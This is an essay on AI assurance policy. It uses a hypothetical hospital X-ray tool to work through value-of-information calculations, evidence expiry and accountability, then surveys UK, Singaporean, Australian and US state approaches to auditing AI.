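"Should we use AI in radiology?" is too vague to test. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, argues that organisations should decide about a use of AI at a particular scope, which includes how much authority the software has, how closely people check it and how many cases it handles. Software that recommends refunds to staff and software that pays them on its own up to a limit need separate decisions and different evidence, even though the business idea is the same. For the hospital, the decision might be whether version 4.0 of the X-ray software should reorder the queue for patients referred by GPs, at one site, for 12 months from April.

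The decision also needs an owner who has the authority to reject the tool and is accountable for the result. That might be the hospital's medical director. It should not be the project team that found the vendor, because that team may be unable or unwilling to reject the tool.

The owner should then list the options, which are rarely just yes and no. The LungIMPACT trial found that faster reports did not lead to faster diagnoses, probably because hospitals lacked the capacity to act on them. Such a hospital might do better to spend the money on CT scans, but testing the software would not reveal this unless someone had listed CT scans as an option.

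The next step is to decide which result would change the choice. The medical director might write down in January that the hospital will not buy the software if it detects fewer than 85% of cancers in a local test. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions, measures and success criteria before anyone knows the results, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. Otherwise, a team that has spent six months on the purchase may decide that 82% is close enough.

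Finally, the owner should record the validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the conclusion to hold. Here they might include the software version, the make of X-ray machine, the mix of patients, and a daily check on the images at the bottom of the queue.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and operating conditions may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the start, and recommends designing the evidence together with the claims it may have to support. If the hospital doesn't record patients' waiting times before it installs the software, it will struggle to show afterwards that waits have become shorter.

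### Buying, releasing, insuring and permitting

Suppose a sound test finds that the X-ray software detects 88% of lung cancers. Four different organisations might want to know this, but each needs a different claim:

| Decision | Who makes it | The claim they need |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | The hospital | The software will do more good here than other uses of the money |
| Releasing | The vendor | The software is acceptably safe for everyone likely to use it, including those who use it badly |
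| Insuring | An insurer | The premiums will cover the claims, even in a bad year |
| Permitting | A regulator | The software meets the minimum requirements that protect the public |

The buyer's claim is about whether the tool would improve on current practice at their own hospital. An 88% detection rate might justify a purchase at a hospital with long queues and spare CT scanners, but not at one where radiologists already read every image the same day.

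A vendor deciding whether to release the software has to consider the different hospitals that might use it, including those that never train their staff and those that use it on children. It also has to consider whether it could withdraw the software if something went wrong. A vendor can switch off an online service, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't get them back, so it needs stronger evidence before release.

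An insurer can accept software that fails fairly often if the failures are predictable and the premium is high enough. It worries more about many failures at once. Suppose it covers 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance per year of a £1m claim, so that it pays £1m a year on average. If the failures are independent, five or more claims will occur in the same year only about once in 300 years. But if every hospital uses the same software and the only danger is a faulty update that hits them all together, the average is still £1m a year, and about once a century the insurer will owe £100m. The insurer cannot use the 88% figure to tell which situation it is in.

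Many insurers are avoiding the decision. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through US general liability and professional policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked. A buyer should therefore not assume its existing insurance covers a failure of the software.

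A regulator's permission applies to every hospital, so it sets a minimum standard and can't depend on whether the software is good value at any particular one. Each hospital still has to decide that for itself, which it fails to do if it treats the permission as a recommendation.

### What a test is worth: a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The hospital believes there is a 70% chance that the X-ray software would suit it. It would gain £1m by deploying suitable software and lose £4m by deploying unsuitable software. If it declined the software, it would neither gain nor lose anything.

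Deploying would lose an average of £0.5m (0.7 × £1m − 0.3 × £4m = −£0.5m), so the hospital should decline. Let *p* be the probability that the software is suitable. Deploying breaks even when *p* × £1m = (1 − *p*) × £4m, which gives *p* = 0.8. The hospital should therefore deploy only if the software is more than 80% likely to be suitable.

Before deciding, it could run the software on its own X-rays. Suitable software would pass this local test 90% of the time and unsuitable software 20% of the time. It could instead ask whether the vendor has a certificate for its management system, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate covers how a company runs its AI work, not how well its products perform. Suppose 95% of vendors of suitable software have one, as do 80% of vendors of unsuitable software.

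It is easiest to see the effect by imagining 100 products like this one:

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Share suitable | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 70 | 30 | 70% | Decline |
| Pass the local test | 63 | 6 | 91% | Deploy |
| Fail the local test | 7 | 24 | 23% | Decline |
| Vendor has the certificate | 66.5 | 24 | 73% | Decline |
| Vendor has no certificate | 3.5 | 6 | 37% | Decline |

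A pass raises the probability from 0.7 to 63/69, or 0.91, which is high enough to justify deploying. Deploying the 69 products that pass would gain 63 × £1m and lose 6 × £4m, a net gain of £39m, or £0.39m for each of the 100 products tested. Without the test the hospital would not deploy and would gain nothing, so the test is worth £0.39m per product before subtracting its cost.

The certificate raises the probability that the software is suitable only to 66.5/90.5, or 0.735. The hospital declines whether or not the vendor has one, so asking about it has no value for this decision. The certificate may accurately describe how the vendor works, but too many vendors of unsuitable software also have one for it to change what the hospital does.

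*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal would reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. If the hospital would deploy the software even after a fail, it would not be using the result, so it would gain nothing by paying for the test.

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) gives the usual rule, which is to run a test only if its value exceeds its cost. A perfect test would be worth £0.7m here, because the hospital would deploy all 70 suitable products and no others. No evidence about suitability can be worth more than that to this decision.

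The same paper warns against judging tests one at a time, as people usually do because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly. The certificate in the hospital example shows why. Assume that suitable products with a certificate are no more likely to pass the local test than suitable products without one, and that the same is true of unsuitable products. If a product passes but its vendor has no certificate, the probability that it is suitable is only 72%, and the hospital should decline it. Avoiding those purchases saves about £16,500 per product on average, so the certificate has a little value alongside the test even though it has none by itself. The certificate could also save the hospital the cost of testing uncertified vendors' products, since the hospital would decline them whatever the result.

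In *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a model that predicts who will die soon after a heart attack. They built the model from the non-US patients in a clinical trial and estimated how much it would be worth to check it on US patients. They assumed that doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 2%, which implies that doctors would accept 49 unnecessary treatments to treat one person who would otherwise die. On that assumption, checking the model on 1,000 patients would be worth 806 more correctly identified patients a year across the US, or equivalently 39,500 fewer unnecessary treatments. Beyond about 4,000 patients, extra data would add little.

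An organisation can start using a model while further evidence is still worth collecting. In the case study in *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, using the heart attack model was the best choice on current evidence. The expected loss from the remaining uncertainty was a quarter of the model's expected gain over treating everyone, so it made sense to use the model and keep studying it. This approach works best when the decision is easy to reverse.

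### When the probabilities are guesses, or other people bear the harm

No hospital knows that the probability is exactly 0.7, but often it doesn't need to. With these payoffs, the local test could change the decision if the hospital's starting probability were anywhere between about 0.47 and 0.97. The certificate alone could change it only between about 0.77 and 0.94. A hospital that can only place the probability between 0.55 and 0.75 therefore knows that the test could matter and that the certificate by itself could not.

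The other numbers may be harder to estimate. If unsuitable software passed the test 40% of the time instead of 20%, the test would be worth £0.15m, and if it passed more than about 52% of the time, the test would be worth nothing. The hospital can learn the pass rate for unsuitable software only from software later found to be unsuitable, and for a new kind of product there may not be any. Without such cases, the calculated value mostly reflects the hospital's own assumptions.

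Changing the options may then be more useful than gathering evidence. Suppose the vendor agrees to an exit clause that limits the hospital's loss to £1m. The break-even probability falls from 80% to 50%. The hospital can then deploy at once, with an expected gain of £0.4m. That is slightly more than the test was worth, and the hospital doesn't need to know how often unsuitable software passes a test.

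A more serious problem is that the £4m covers only the hospital's own loss. Suppose unsuitable software would also do £6m of harm to patients, through late diagnoses and needless scans. If the hospital counts that harm, it should deploy the software only if the probability that it is suitable is above 91%. The probability after a pass is still just above this threshold, but the test is now worth only £0.03m. If the harm to patients were £7m, the hospital should decline even after a pass. A hospital that counted only its own losses would deploy after a pass in both cases.

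Counting the harm does not fully solve the problem either. Patients at the bottom of the queue haven't agreed to wait longer so that others can be seen sooner, and an average does not show who loses. Srivastava deals with part of this by requiring a proposed use to pass separate checks on risk and value, so a large expected profit cannot make up for an unacceptable risk. Somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable, and the people at risk may have no part in that decision.

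### Why a successful pilot may not justify expansion

Organisations often run a small pilot and expand if it goes well. In one of Srivastava's imaginary cases, software handles refund requests, 1% of which it should refuse. Each mistaken payment costs the company $200, and it will tolerate losses of up to $300,000 a year. Staff can review 600 payments a day before the money goes out, and they catch 85% of the bad ones they review.

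| | Pilot | Proposed expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 300 | 1,644 |
| Expected yearly loss with no reviewers | $219,000 | $1,200,120 |
| Share of bad payments the company must stop | None | 75% |
| Share that the reviewers would stop | 85% | 31% |

The pilot would have stayed within the limit even if the reviewers had done no work, so its success is no evidence that they could cope with the expansion. With the same staff, the company could handle about 920 requests a day.

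Srivastava therefore doesn't let evidence carry over automatically. Results from software that only made recommendations never count towards letting it act alone, and results from a smaller volume count only if someone has justified and evaluated the assumption that they still apply at the larger one. If a required check lacks suitable evidence, the outcome is "insufficient", and the pilot continues. The rules are sensible, but Srivastava has tried them only on made-up cases, and the thresholds still need testing in real organisations.

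### Decision gates that can return "inconclusive"

Software companies already automate some decisions of this kind. When a programmer submits a change, a series of automatic checks can accept or block it. Some companies now include checks by language models that look for bugs. If a provider replaces the model behind such a check, the check will keep producing findings with no sign of the change, even though it may no longer deserve trust.

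Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks whether current evidence supports relying on an AI agent that audits software security (*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*). The program ties each piece of evidence to a particular claim and to the model, code, instructions and period that produced it. It returns one of four results: pass, pass with exceptions, fail or inconclusive. If required evidence is missing or out of date, the result is inconclusive, however good the rest of the evidence looks.

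The company's policy, which is separate from the evidence, determines what happens next. One company might block any change with an inconclusive result, while another might allow it and record an exception. The policy can also alter the result. When Lupo and colleagues applied a stricter policy to the same evidence, a "pass with exceptions" became a "fail".

They tested the program on RepoAudit, a bug-finding tool, which they had run 40 times with each of two OpenAI models. When they switched from one model to the other, the program rejected the evidence from the old model and returned "inconclusive". After a change of policy, the program updated one result in at most 1.1 milliseconds and 1,000 results in at most 1.62 seconds, within the five seconds they had allowed.

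The speed is less impressive than it looks, because the 1,000 cases used copies of the same evidence and the timings exclude the slow work of collecting new evidence. The experiment also used a single toy benchmark on one computer. It did not test whether RepoAudit finds bugs accurately, or how developers respond when a gate repeatedly delays their work. The program can react only to changes it can observe, so it might miss a model change that the provider does not disclose.

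The fourth result, "inconclusive", is the most useful idea here, and people can apply it without a computer. A hospital whose local test breaks down halfway still doesn't know whether the software is suitable. If it hasn't bought the software yet, it can wait. If the software is already sorting X-rays, switching it off may also cause harm, so the hospital should decide before the test whether an inconclusive result means stopping, adding human checks or carrying on for a fixed time.

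### Three decisions described by Resaro

Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes three real cases in which decision-makers received test results. Resaro led the paper, carried out the tests and sells this kind of assurance, so it had a strong incentive to choose cases that went well.

Its method gives a product about 15 separate grades, from A to E, in language that managers can understand. It doesn't combine them into one score, because a good grade for accuracy could then hide a bad one for security. The buyer decides which grades are good enough for its own use.

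In the first case, the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg wanted a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about its yearly crime statistics, which it had always published as a PDF of several hundred pages. The launch was due weeks before a state election. Resaro graded the chatbot on 12 points, including whether its answers were accurate and whether users could trick it into misbehaving. The grades were the main basis for the recommendation to the minister, but ministry staff also read individual test questions to see where the chatbot performed poorly and whether those weaknesses mattered. The minister approved the launch, and Resaro says the chatbot has performed as expected since.

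This decision was well prepared in most respects. It had a clear owner and a date, and the ministry could have published the PDF as usual if the chatbot had done badly. But Resaro doesn't report the chatbot's grades or say what grade would have stopped the launch. Without those, an outsider can't tell whether the tests could have changed the minister's mind or only provided reassurance.

The second case is better evidence that testing can change what people do. A legal research service answered lawyers' questions by finding relevant laws and judgments and summarising them. Testing showed that its answers were faithful to the documents it found, but that it often missed the most relevant ones. The engineers could therefore concentrate on the search, whereas a single accuracy score might have led them to work on the summaries.

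In the third case, a healthcare provider was considering software to pick out abnormal chest X-rays at its local clinics. Resaro compared the software with a practising radiologist and examined where to set the threshold for flagging an X-ray, since a lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The results informed a pilot at one clinic. A step this modest was suitable because the results could not have shown whether patients would be treated sooner.

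### Assurance that comes after the choice

Suppose the hospital signs its contract first and runs the local test three months later. By then, stopping would save only £0.5m of the £4m it stands to lose, because it has already spent the rest. The hospital will now carry on unless the software fails the test. The test is just as accurate, but it is worth £0.05m instead of £0.39m. Late assurance can still help the hospital limit the damage or choose better next time, but it can't prevent most of the loss, as a test before signing could have.

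A study of a new assurance process found the same problem in practice. In June 2026 Kim and colleagues published a prototype for outside assurers, with four parts:

- a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage of an AI project, from the first idea to monitoring;
- interview questions for everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects;
- a grid for grading both the process and its results at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading";
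- a template for the final report, which gives the whole system one of four ratings, the first of which is that the assurer did not get enough access to judge.

They tried it on two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four people. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinion of the process.

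The interviews revealed problems. The company had built its labelling tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The future users had hardly been consulted, disliked the tool during testing, and never got to use it in their daily work. At the housing agency, an employee who would use the system wanted to know how it would affect people but had no way to find out.

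The company had already abandoned the labelling tool when Kim and colleagues examined it. They conclude that an organisation that can have assurance only once should probably have it at the start, when it is deciding whether the project is worth doing. Starting early also helps because, by the time of the interviews, staff had left or forgotten details. The advice is convincing for a project that nobody wants, but it would be risky for the X-ray software, because an assurer who looked only at the original idea would have no images to test.

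Most of the experts thought the process was sound and usable, but this is weak evidence that it works. They had seen a ten-minute presentation of the process but had not used it. Kim and colleagues had not examined the data, the models' performance or the documentation of either system, so they tested the half of their grid that deals with results much less than the half that deals with process. They recruited the experts partly through their own contacts. PwC, which sells assurance, and the US standards institute NIST helped to fund the research. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

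The final rating is also a poor basis for a decision. It compares a system with good practice in general and gives every category equal weight. The hospital might not care that the vendor's original business plan was "basic" but care a lot about monitoring. It also could not determine from an overall rating whether the software has more than an 80% chance of suiting it.

### Expired evidence

An assurance conclusion can become wrong without anyone having made a mistake. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to lose its standing automatically when one of the conditions it depends on stops being true. They suggest matching the checks to how fast things change:

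| What changes | When to check | A question about the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly: governance, safety culture, security | Once or twice a year | Does the vendor still retest every update? |
| In steps: releases, serious incidents | Each time | Is this still version 4.0? Why did it miss that tumour? |
| Constantly: behaviour, settings, patterns of use | Continuously, by automatic monitoring | Why has the share of images marked suspicious risen from 30% to 45%? |

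An expiry date is simpler. Srivastava sets a limit of 180 days on tests of safety controls, and cancels the credit for a pass if a later test fails. An expiry date limits how long people rely on a test after a change that nobody noticed. But it is crude, because an update could make a test out of date the next day, and a test of software that never changes might still be sound after two years.

It is harder to say which changes should matter. The hospital can't repeat its full test after each of the vendor's 60 updates a year, but if it ignores them all, the software could gradually become something that nobody has tested. Brundage and colleagues admit there is no agreement yet on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new assessment, and warn auditors against overreacting. The hospital could run every update on a small fixed set of images overnight, and repeat the full test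 only if the results changed by more than an agreed amount or the vendor had replaced the underlying model.

When the evidence expires, the hospital no longer knows whether the software is safe, and should treat the old result like an inconclusive one. Expiry alone does not show that the software has become unsafe.

### Who answers for the decision

A favourable report tempts the decision's owner to stop thinking. If the software later misses cancers, the medical director can blame the assurer, the assurer can cite the limits in the report, and the vendor can say that the hospital chose to use the software.

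British financial regulators have dealt with this for years, because banks rely on outside companies for much of their computing. The Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance *Access, audit, and information rights* says that banks and insurers that outsource important services may use a supplier's certificates and reports, but should not assume that the "mere existence" of these documents is sufficient evidence. They should check that the documents are up to date and cover the systems they actually depend on. Both the body that issues a certificate and the person who reviews it at the bank need suitable expertise. The bank should also keep the right to ask for more information and to inspect the supplier's premises, and use these rights when appropriate. The Prudential Regulation Authority also warns firms not to become "empty shells", which have handed over so much that they can no longer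 meet its basic conditions for a regulated firm.

The reasoning behind these rules also applies to a hospital buying X-ray software, although the rules themselves don't. The assurer is responsible for its conclusion, and if it was careless the hospital may have a claim against it. But the hospital chose how much risk to accept and decided that the software was a better use of the money than more CT scans. Insurance can pay for some of the hospital's losses, but it doesn't change who made those decisions.

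The medical director can reasonably take the detection rate on trust from a competent assurer, since the hospital hired the assurer because it could not do the work itself. But the director should know which patients the test covered, what the assurer could not examine and which change would make the result out of date. The director should also be able to name a result that would have led the hospital to decline the AI system.

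## What government guidance does

The Prudential Regulation Authority can expect banks to look behind a supplier's certificate because it regulates them. Most official guidance on AI assurance has no such power behind it, and a hospital can read all of it, agree with it and do nothing. Governments influence assurance in other ways too:

| Role | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Defining terms | The UK's definition of AI assurance | What people mean when they ask for it |
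| Advising organisations | The UK's 2024 introduction | What a willing organisation does next |
| Building a market of assurers | Training, grants, registers of auditors | Whom an organisation can hire, and how good they are |
| Buying assured systems | California's conditions for AI vendors that want state contracts | Which products the government will pay for |
| Requiring assurance by law | Illinois's audits of frontier developers | What a company must do |

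A government changes decisions directly only through what it buys and what it requires by law. If a health service refuses to buy X-ray software without an independent test on patients referred by GPs, the vendor has to arrange the test or lose the sale. If a law requires the test, the vendor also needs it to sell to private hospitals. A definition, a guide or a training course affects the vendor only if somebody chooses to use it.

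The other roles still matter, because a duty to have an audit achieves little if nobody is competent to do one or people disagree about what an audit is. A statute can also build the market for audits instead of requiring them. California has passed a law that controls who may sell certain AI audits but doesn't require anyone to buy one.

### The UK from 2021 to 2024

CDEI's 2021 roadmap was a non-binding plan for developing a market in AI assurance. Its aims were more demand for assurance, competition among suppliers, technical standards, an accountable profession, regulation that assurers could check AI systems against, and closer links between industry and independent researchers.

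The 2024 *Introduction to AI assurance* was mainly advice. It suggested that organisations check which existing laws apply to them, train their staff, review their internal governance, watch for guidance from regulators and consider helping to write standards. This is reasonable for a company that already wants to do assurance but doesn't know where to begin. It does not specify how much evidence a hospital, for example, should have before it installs X-ray software.

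In November 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, the first study of the UK's AI assurance market. The department promised a website collecting its guidance, a toolkit for small firms, a tool for comparing terminology across countries and a roadmap for third-party assurance. It also repeated the government's intention to place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI. All of these measures except the binding requirements belong to the first three roles.

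### 524 companies, 161 firms or 84 specialists

DSIT estimated that 524 companies supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK in 2024. They employed 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. The total includes some unlikely assurers:

| Type of company | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which sell assurance among other things | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
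| Companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house | 33 |

A hospital looking for an outside examiner would have far fewer than 524 suppliers to choose from, because many sell training or consultancy rather than examining systems. The 84 specialists are mostly small and account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion. An earlier government study found only 17 specialists. DSIT treats the rise to 84 as rapid growth, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

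The September 2025 roadmap counts 524 companies in its foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" a page or so later. The UK government credits the 161 to the same November 2024 analysis that produced the 524, so the difference doesn't mean the market shrank. Most likely, 161 counts only firms that are based in the UK and whose business is assurance, while 524 counts every company active in the market. The roadmap doesn't give the rule for the narrower count, and no combination of the four groups above adds up to 161, so it can't be a simple subtotal. Anyone quoting either figure should say which kind of company it covers, and the 84 is the safest figure for a claim about specialists.

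The forecasts differ for a clearer reason. DSIT's 2024 forecast of £6.53 billion by 2035 assumes that the market keeps growing at the rate of the previous five years, even if many obstacles remain. The roadmap's forecast of £18.8 billion assumes that the barriers to adopting AI come down. From a starting point of £1.01 billion, the first requires growth of about 18% a year for 11 years, and the second about 30%. Both are projections from a young market that DSIT had measured once, and neither is much use for deciding policy.

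### People, processes or firms

The 2025 roadmap starts from the problem that buyers cannot tell good assurers from bad ones. The UK government considered three ways of helping them, and left certification of AI products themselves out of its scope. If the hospital hired a firm to check the X-ray software for bias, each would give it a different kind of information:

| Option | What somebody would check | What the hospital would learn |
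|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | The individual assurer's skills and conduct | The person doing the work is qualified |
| Process certification | A method, such as the firm's bias audit | The firm uses a recognised method |
| Accreditation | The firm's competence and impartiality | The firm is fit to do this kind of work |

The government chose to start with people, mostly because the other two depend on standards that are missing or new. A certifier cannot approve a method for auditing bias unless experts broadly agree on a good one, and the roadmap warns that certifying methods too soon could imply "consensus where it does not exist". A certified firm would also find it harder to change its method as practice improved. Assurers often combine methods to suit the client, so it is unclear which combination a certificate should cover.

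Cost was another objection. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have stayed out because of the expense. Cost could deter small assurers in the same way.

Accreditation was similarly difficult because assurers offer such varied services that few general requirements would fit them all, and accreditors had few standards to use. UKAS was still running its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001 when the roadmap came out.

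A person's knowledge of statistics, law and risk stays useful when methods change, so a qualification should go out of date more slowly than a certified process. The UK also had an existing model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for cyber security professionals. The government proposed starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature, and it rejected setting up a regulator for the profession immediately because it considered this premature.

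Starting with auditors' qualifications has its own problems. The Alan Turing Institute studied auditors' skills for the government and found that auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. It also found that assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. A qualification cannot be much better than the training behind it, and it doesn't make auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them.

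The reasoning is still fairly persuasive for 2025, but one of its premises has weakened. The roadmap says no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. UKAS has since accredited bodies to certify AI management systems, and has accredited PECB to certify the people who audit them. Accreditation has moved faster than the roadmap predicted, at least for management systems.

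### The consortium and the £11 million fund

The consortium meant to build the profession started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, and is chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an announcement from the technology trade association techUK, describes who does what. BCS leads on professionalisation, and techUK runs a group representing companies that build, buy and assure AI. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, and the AI Security Institute handle innovation and measurement.

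In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills that different assurance jobs need, and list the information assurers need from their clients. The list may be the most useful of these to a buyer, because if it were agreed and included access to test data for bias audits, a hospital could ask why a vendor had withheld that access. None of this existed at the launch, and a certification scheme would come only afterwards.

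BCS called for registration of AI assurance professionals before the government adopted the idea, and techUK says BCS brings "certification expertise" to the work. Because BCS certifies people, it has an interest in concluding that certification is needed. That doesn't make it a bad choice, since the consortium needs someone who knows how to run a certification scheme, but the consortium should publish its reasons if it recommends one.

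The AI Assurance Innovation Fund is the roadmap's main spending commitment. The UK government set aside £11 million for new ways of assuring highly capable systems, with the first round due to open in spring 2026. In June techUK listed the consortium's tasks in detail but named no project that the fund had supported. The £11 million is about 1% of the market's estimated value in 2024, so it could pay for some useful research but would not change the market much by itself. An earlier government competition spent a little over £500,000 on four ways of testing for bias, which suggests that the fund could support many small projects.

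Conservative ministers published the 2021 and 2024 documents, and Keir Starmer's Labour government published the market study and the third-party roadmap, so the policy has survived one change of government. But it is not set in statute, so a later government could abandon it without Parliament's approval.

### Singapore: testing real applications

Singapore has put more of its effort into testing. AI Verify, launched in 2022, combines software tests of a system with a checklist about how the company runs it. Companies use it voluntarily, usually on their own systems, and it sets no ethical standard to pass. Kaye and Dixon's criticism of its use of SHAP matters more than it would for a written guide, because a company that runs the software gets SHAP's results even if no one on its staff knows the method's weaknesses.

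In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which the Singapore government set up to develop AI assurance tools, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair had to decide what could go wrong with the organisation's application, find a way to test it, and report what they had learned. The UK government cites the pilot as an example of another country paying for assurance research.

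The foundation drew four practical lessons:

- **Start from the use.** The risks that matter depend on the application. An airline's refund assistant and a hospital's letter-writer might use the same model and still need different tests.
- **Expect to make your own test data.** Hardly anyone had a suitable set of questions ready, so the testers had to write realistic and awkward cases.
- **Test the steps as well as the answer.** Testing only the final answer may not show which step failed, as Resaro's work on the legal research service illustrates.
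- **Use AI to grade AI carefully.** A language model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but people need to check a sample of its marks.

The pilot cannot show that testing made anything safer, because the participants had volunteered and there was no matching group of untested applications. It did produce experience of assurers and deployers trying to agree on a test, which the UK's documents largely lack. In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where more companies can try the same thing.

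### Australia: governments assuring their own AI

In June 2024, Australia's federal, state and territory ministers agreed to a national framework for the assurance of AI in government. It covers the public sector's own use of AI and applies the country's eight AI ethics principles through five "cornerstones": governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement.

When a government writes a framework for its own departments, it can set requirements as well as give advice. If a health department wants software to sort X-rays, ministers can require it to assess the risks first, write the assurance terms into the tender and name the official accountable for the result. The UK's general guidance leaves these decisions to each organisation.

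How far this happens depends on each government, because the national framework lets each one decide how to apply it. New South Wales had already made an assessment compulsory for its agencies' AI projects in 2022. Much of the work is also first-party, meaning that an agency assesses a project it wants to go ahead. An honest self-assessment may still stop a bad project early, as Kim and colleagues hoped outside assurance would, but citizens have less reason to trust it than an independent audit.

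### What the American state laws require

Four state laws of 2026 are often described together as laws on third-party AI audits. Only one of them makes anybody have an audit.

| Law | What it does | Must anyone have an audit? | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, HB 797 (April) | Orders a study of whether to set up a scheme for independent verifiers | No | Report due 1 November 2026 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (6 July) | Makes the largest frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
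| California, SB 813 (9 September) | Directs a state agency to write criteria for designating expert auditors | No | 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 (9 September) | Sets up a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from certain work | No | 1 January 2029 |

Fathom (2026), a group that promotes independent verification organisations, announced Virginia as the first state to advance the idea through legislation. Under Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), a commission must evaluate whether a framework is feasible and what it would cost. The commission considers licensing only if it favours having a framework, so it could lawfully have recommended nothing. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* goes further than the act's text, describing it as directing the commission to recommend legislation to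 license such bodies.

Illinois's AI safety law requires independent audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers' safety practices and the first to require independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's briefing, confirms that the frontier AI laws of California and New York don't require such audits.

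The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. An auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

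This is a proper audit, with criteria and findings, but the company writes many of the criteria. Two developers could therefore get equally favourable reports for keeping very different promises, as under the White House Accord. Readers should read the framework before the audit.

The Act is stricter about access than most voluntary arrangements. The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive files on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which Brundage and colleagues would not accept for an audit at AAL-3.

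The Act's text says the audit covers "the requirements of this Section", although Cooley describes it as covering compliance with the whole Act. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor would examine how the company's framework deals with incidents but would not clearly have to check whether the company had reported them on time. The developer may also redact the audit report before publishing it, for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and it sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The regulator may therefore learn less from the audit than the company does.

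The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase refers to a large body of rules in financial auditing, but few standards for auditing frontier AI are generally accepted yet. The first auditors in 2028 will therefore partly decide what the phrase means for frontier AI.

**California.** SB 813, as enacted, directs the Government Operations Agency to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". It states that no developer has to engage one and that the state does not endorse any AI system. Amendments on 24 August, before the bill passed, removed a proposed state commission that would have had the power to develop safety standards. Some summaries still describe the commission, including the one above the enacted text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026).

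The law has one indirect effect. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed a standard identified under the law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might pay for an audit to improve its position in court, so the law would weakly encourage audits without requiring them.

AB 1405 governs who may audit AI. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must follow rules on independence, may not accept a job with the client during the audit, and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. The ban on unregistered auditors covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws*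 (2026) also notes. An assurer could probably test the X-ray software's accuracy without registering if a hospital wanted the result only for its own information.

California has regulated auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire one. Illinois will require audits from January 2028 but has not regulated the auditors, and no state has registered any yet. The White House Accord adds a voluntary federal promise that covers some of the same companies.

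California has more immediate influence as a customer. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the state now requires AI vendors seeking its contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. These vendors have to respond long before 2028. Whether their responses amount to assurance depends on what evidence the state accepts, because a signed promise would be much weaker evidence than a test.

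### The case for waiting

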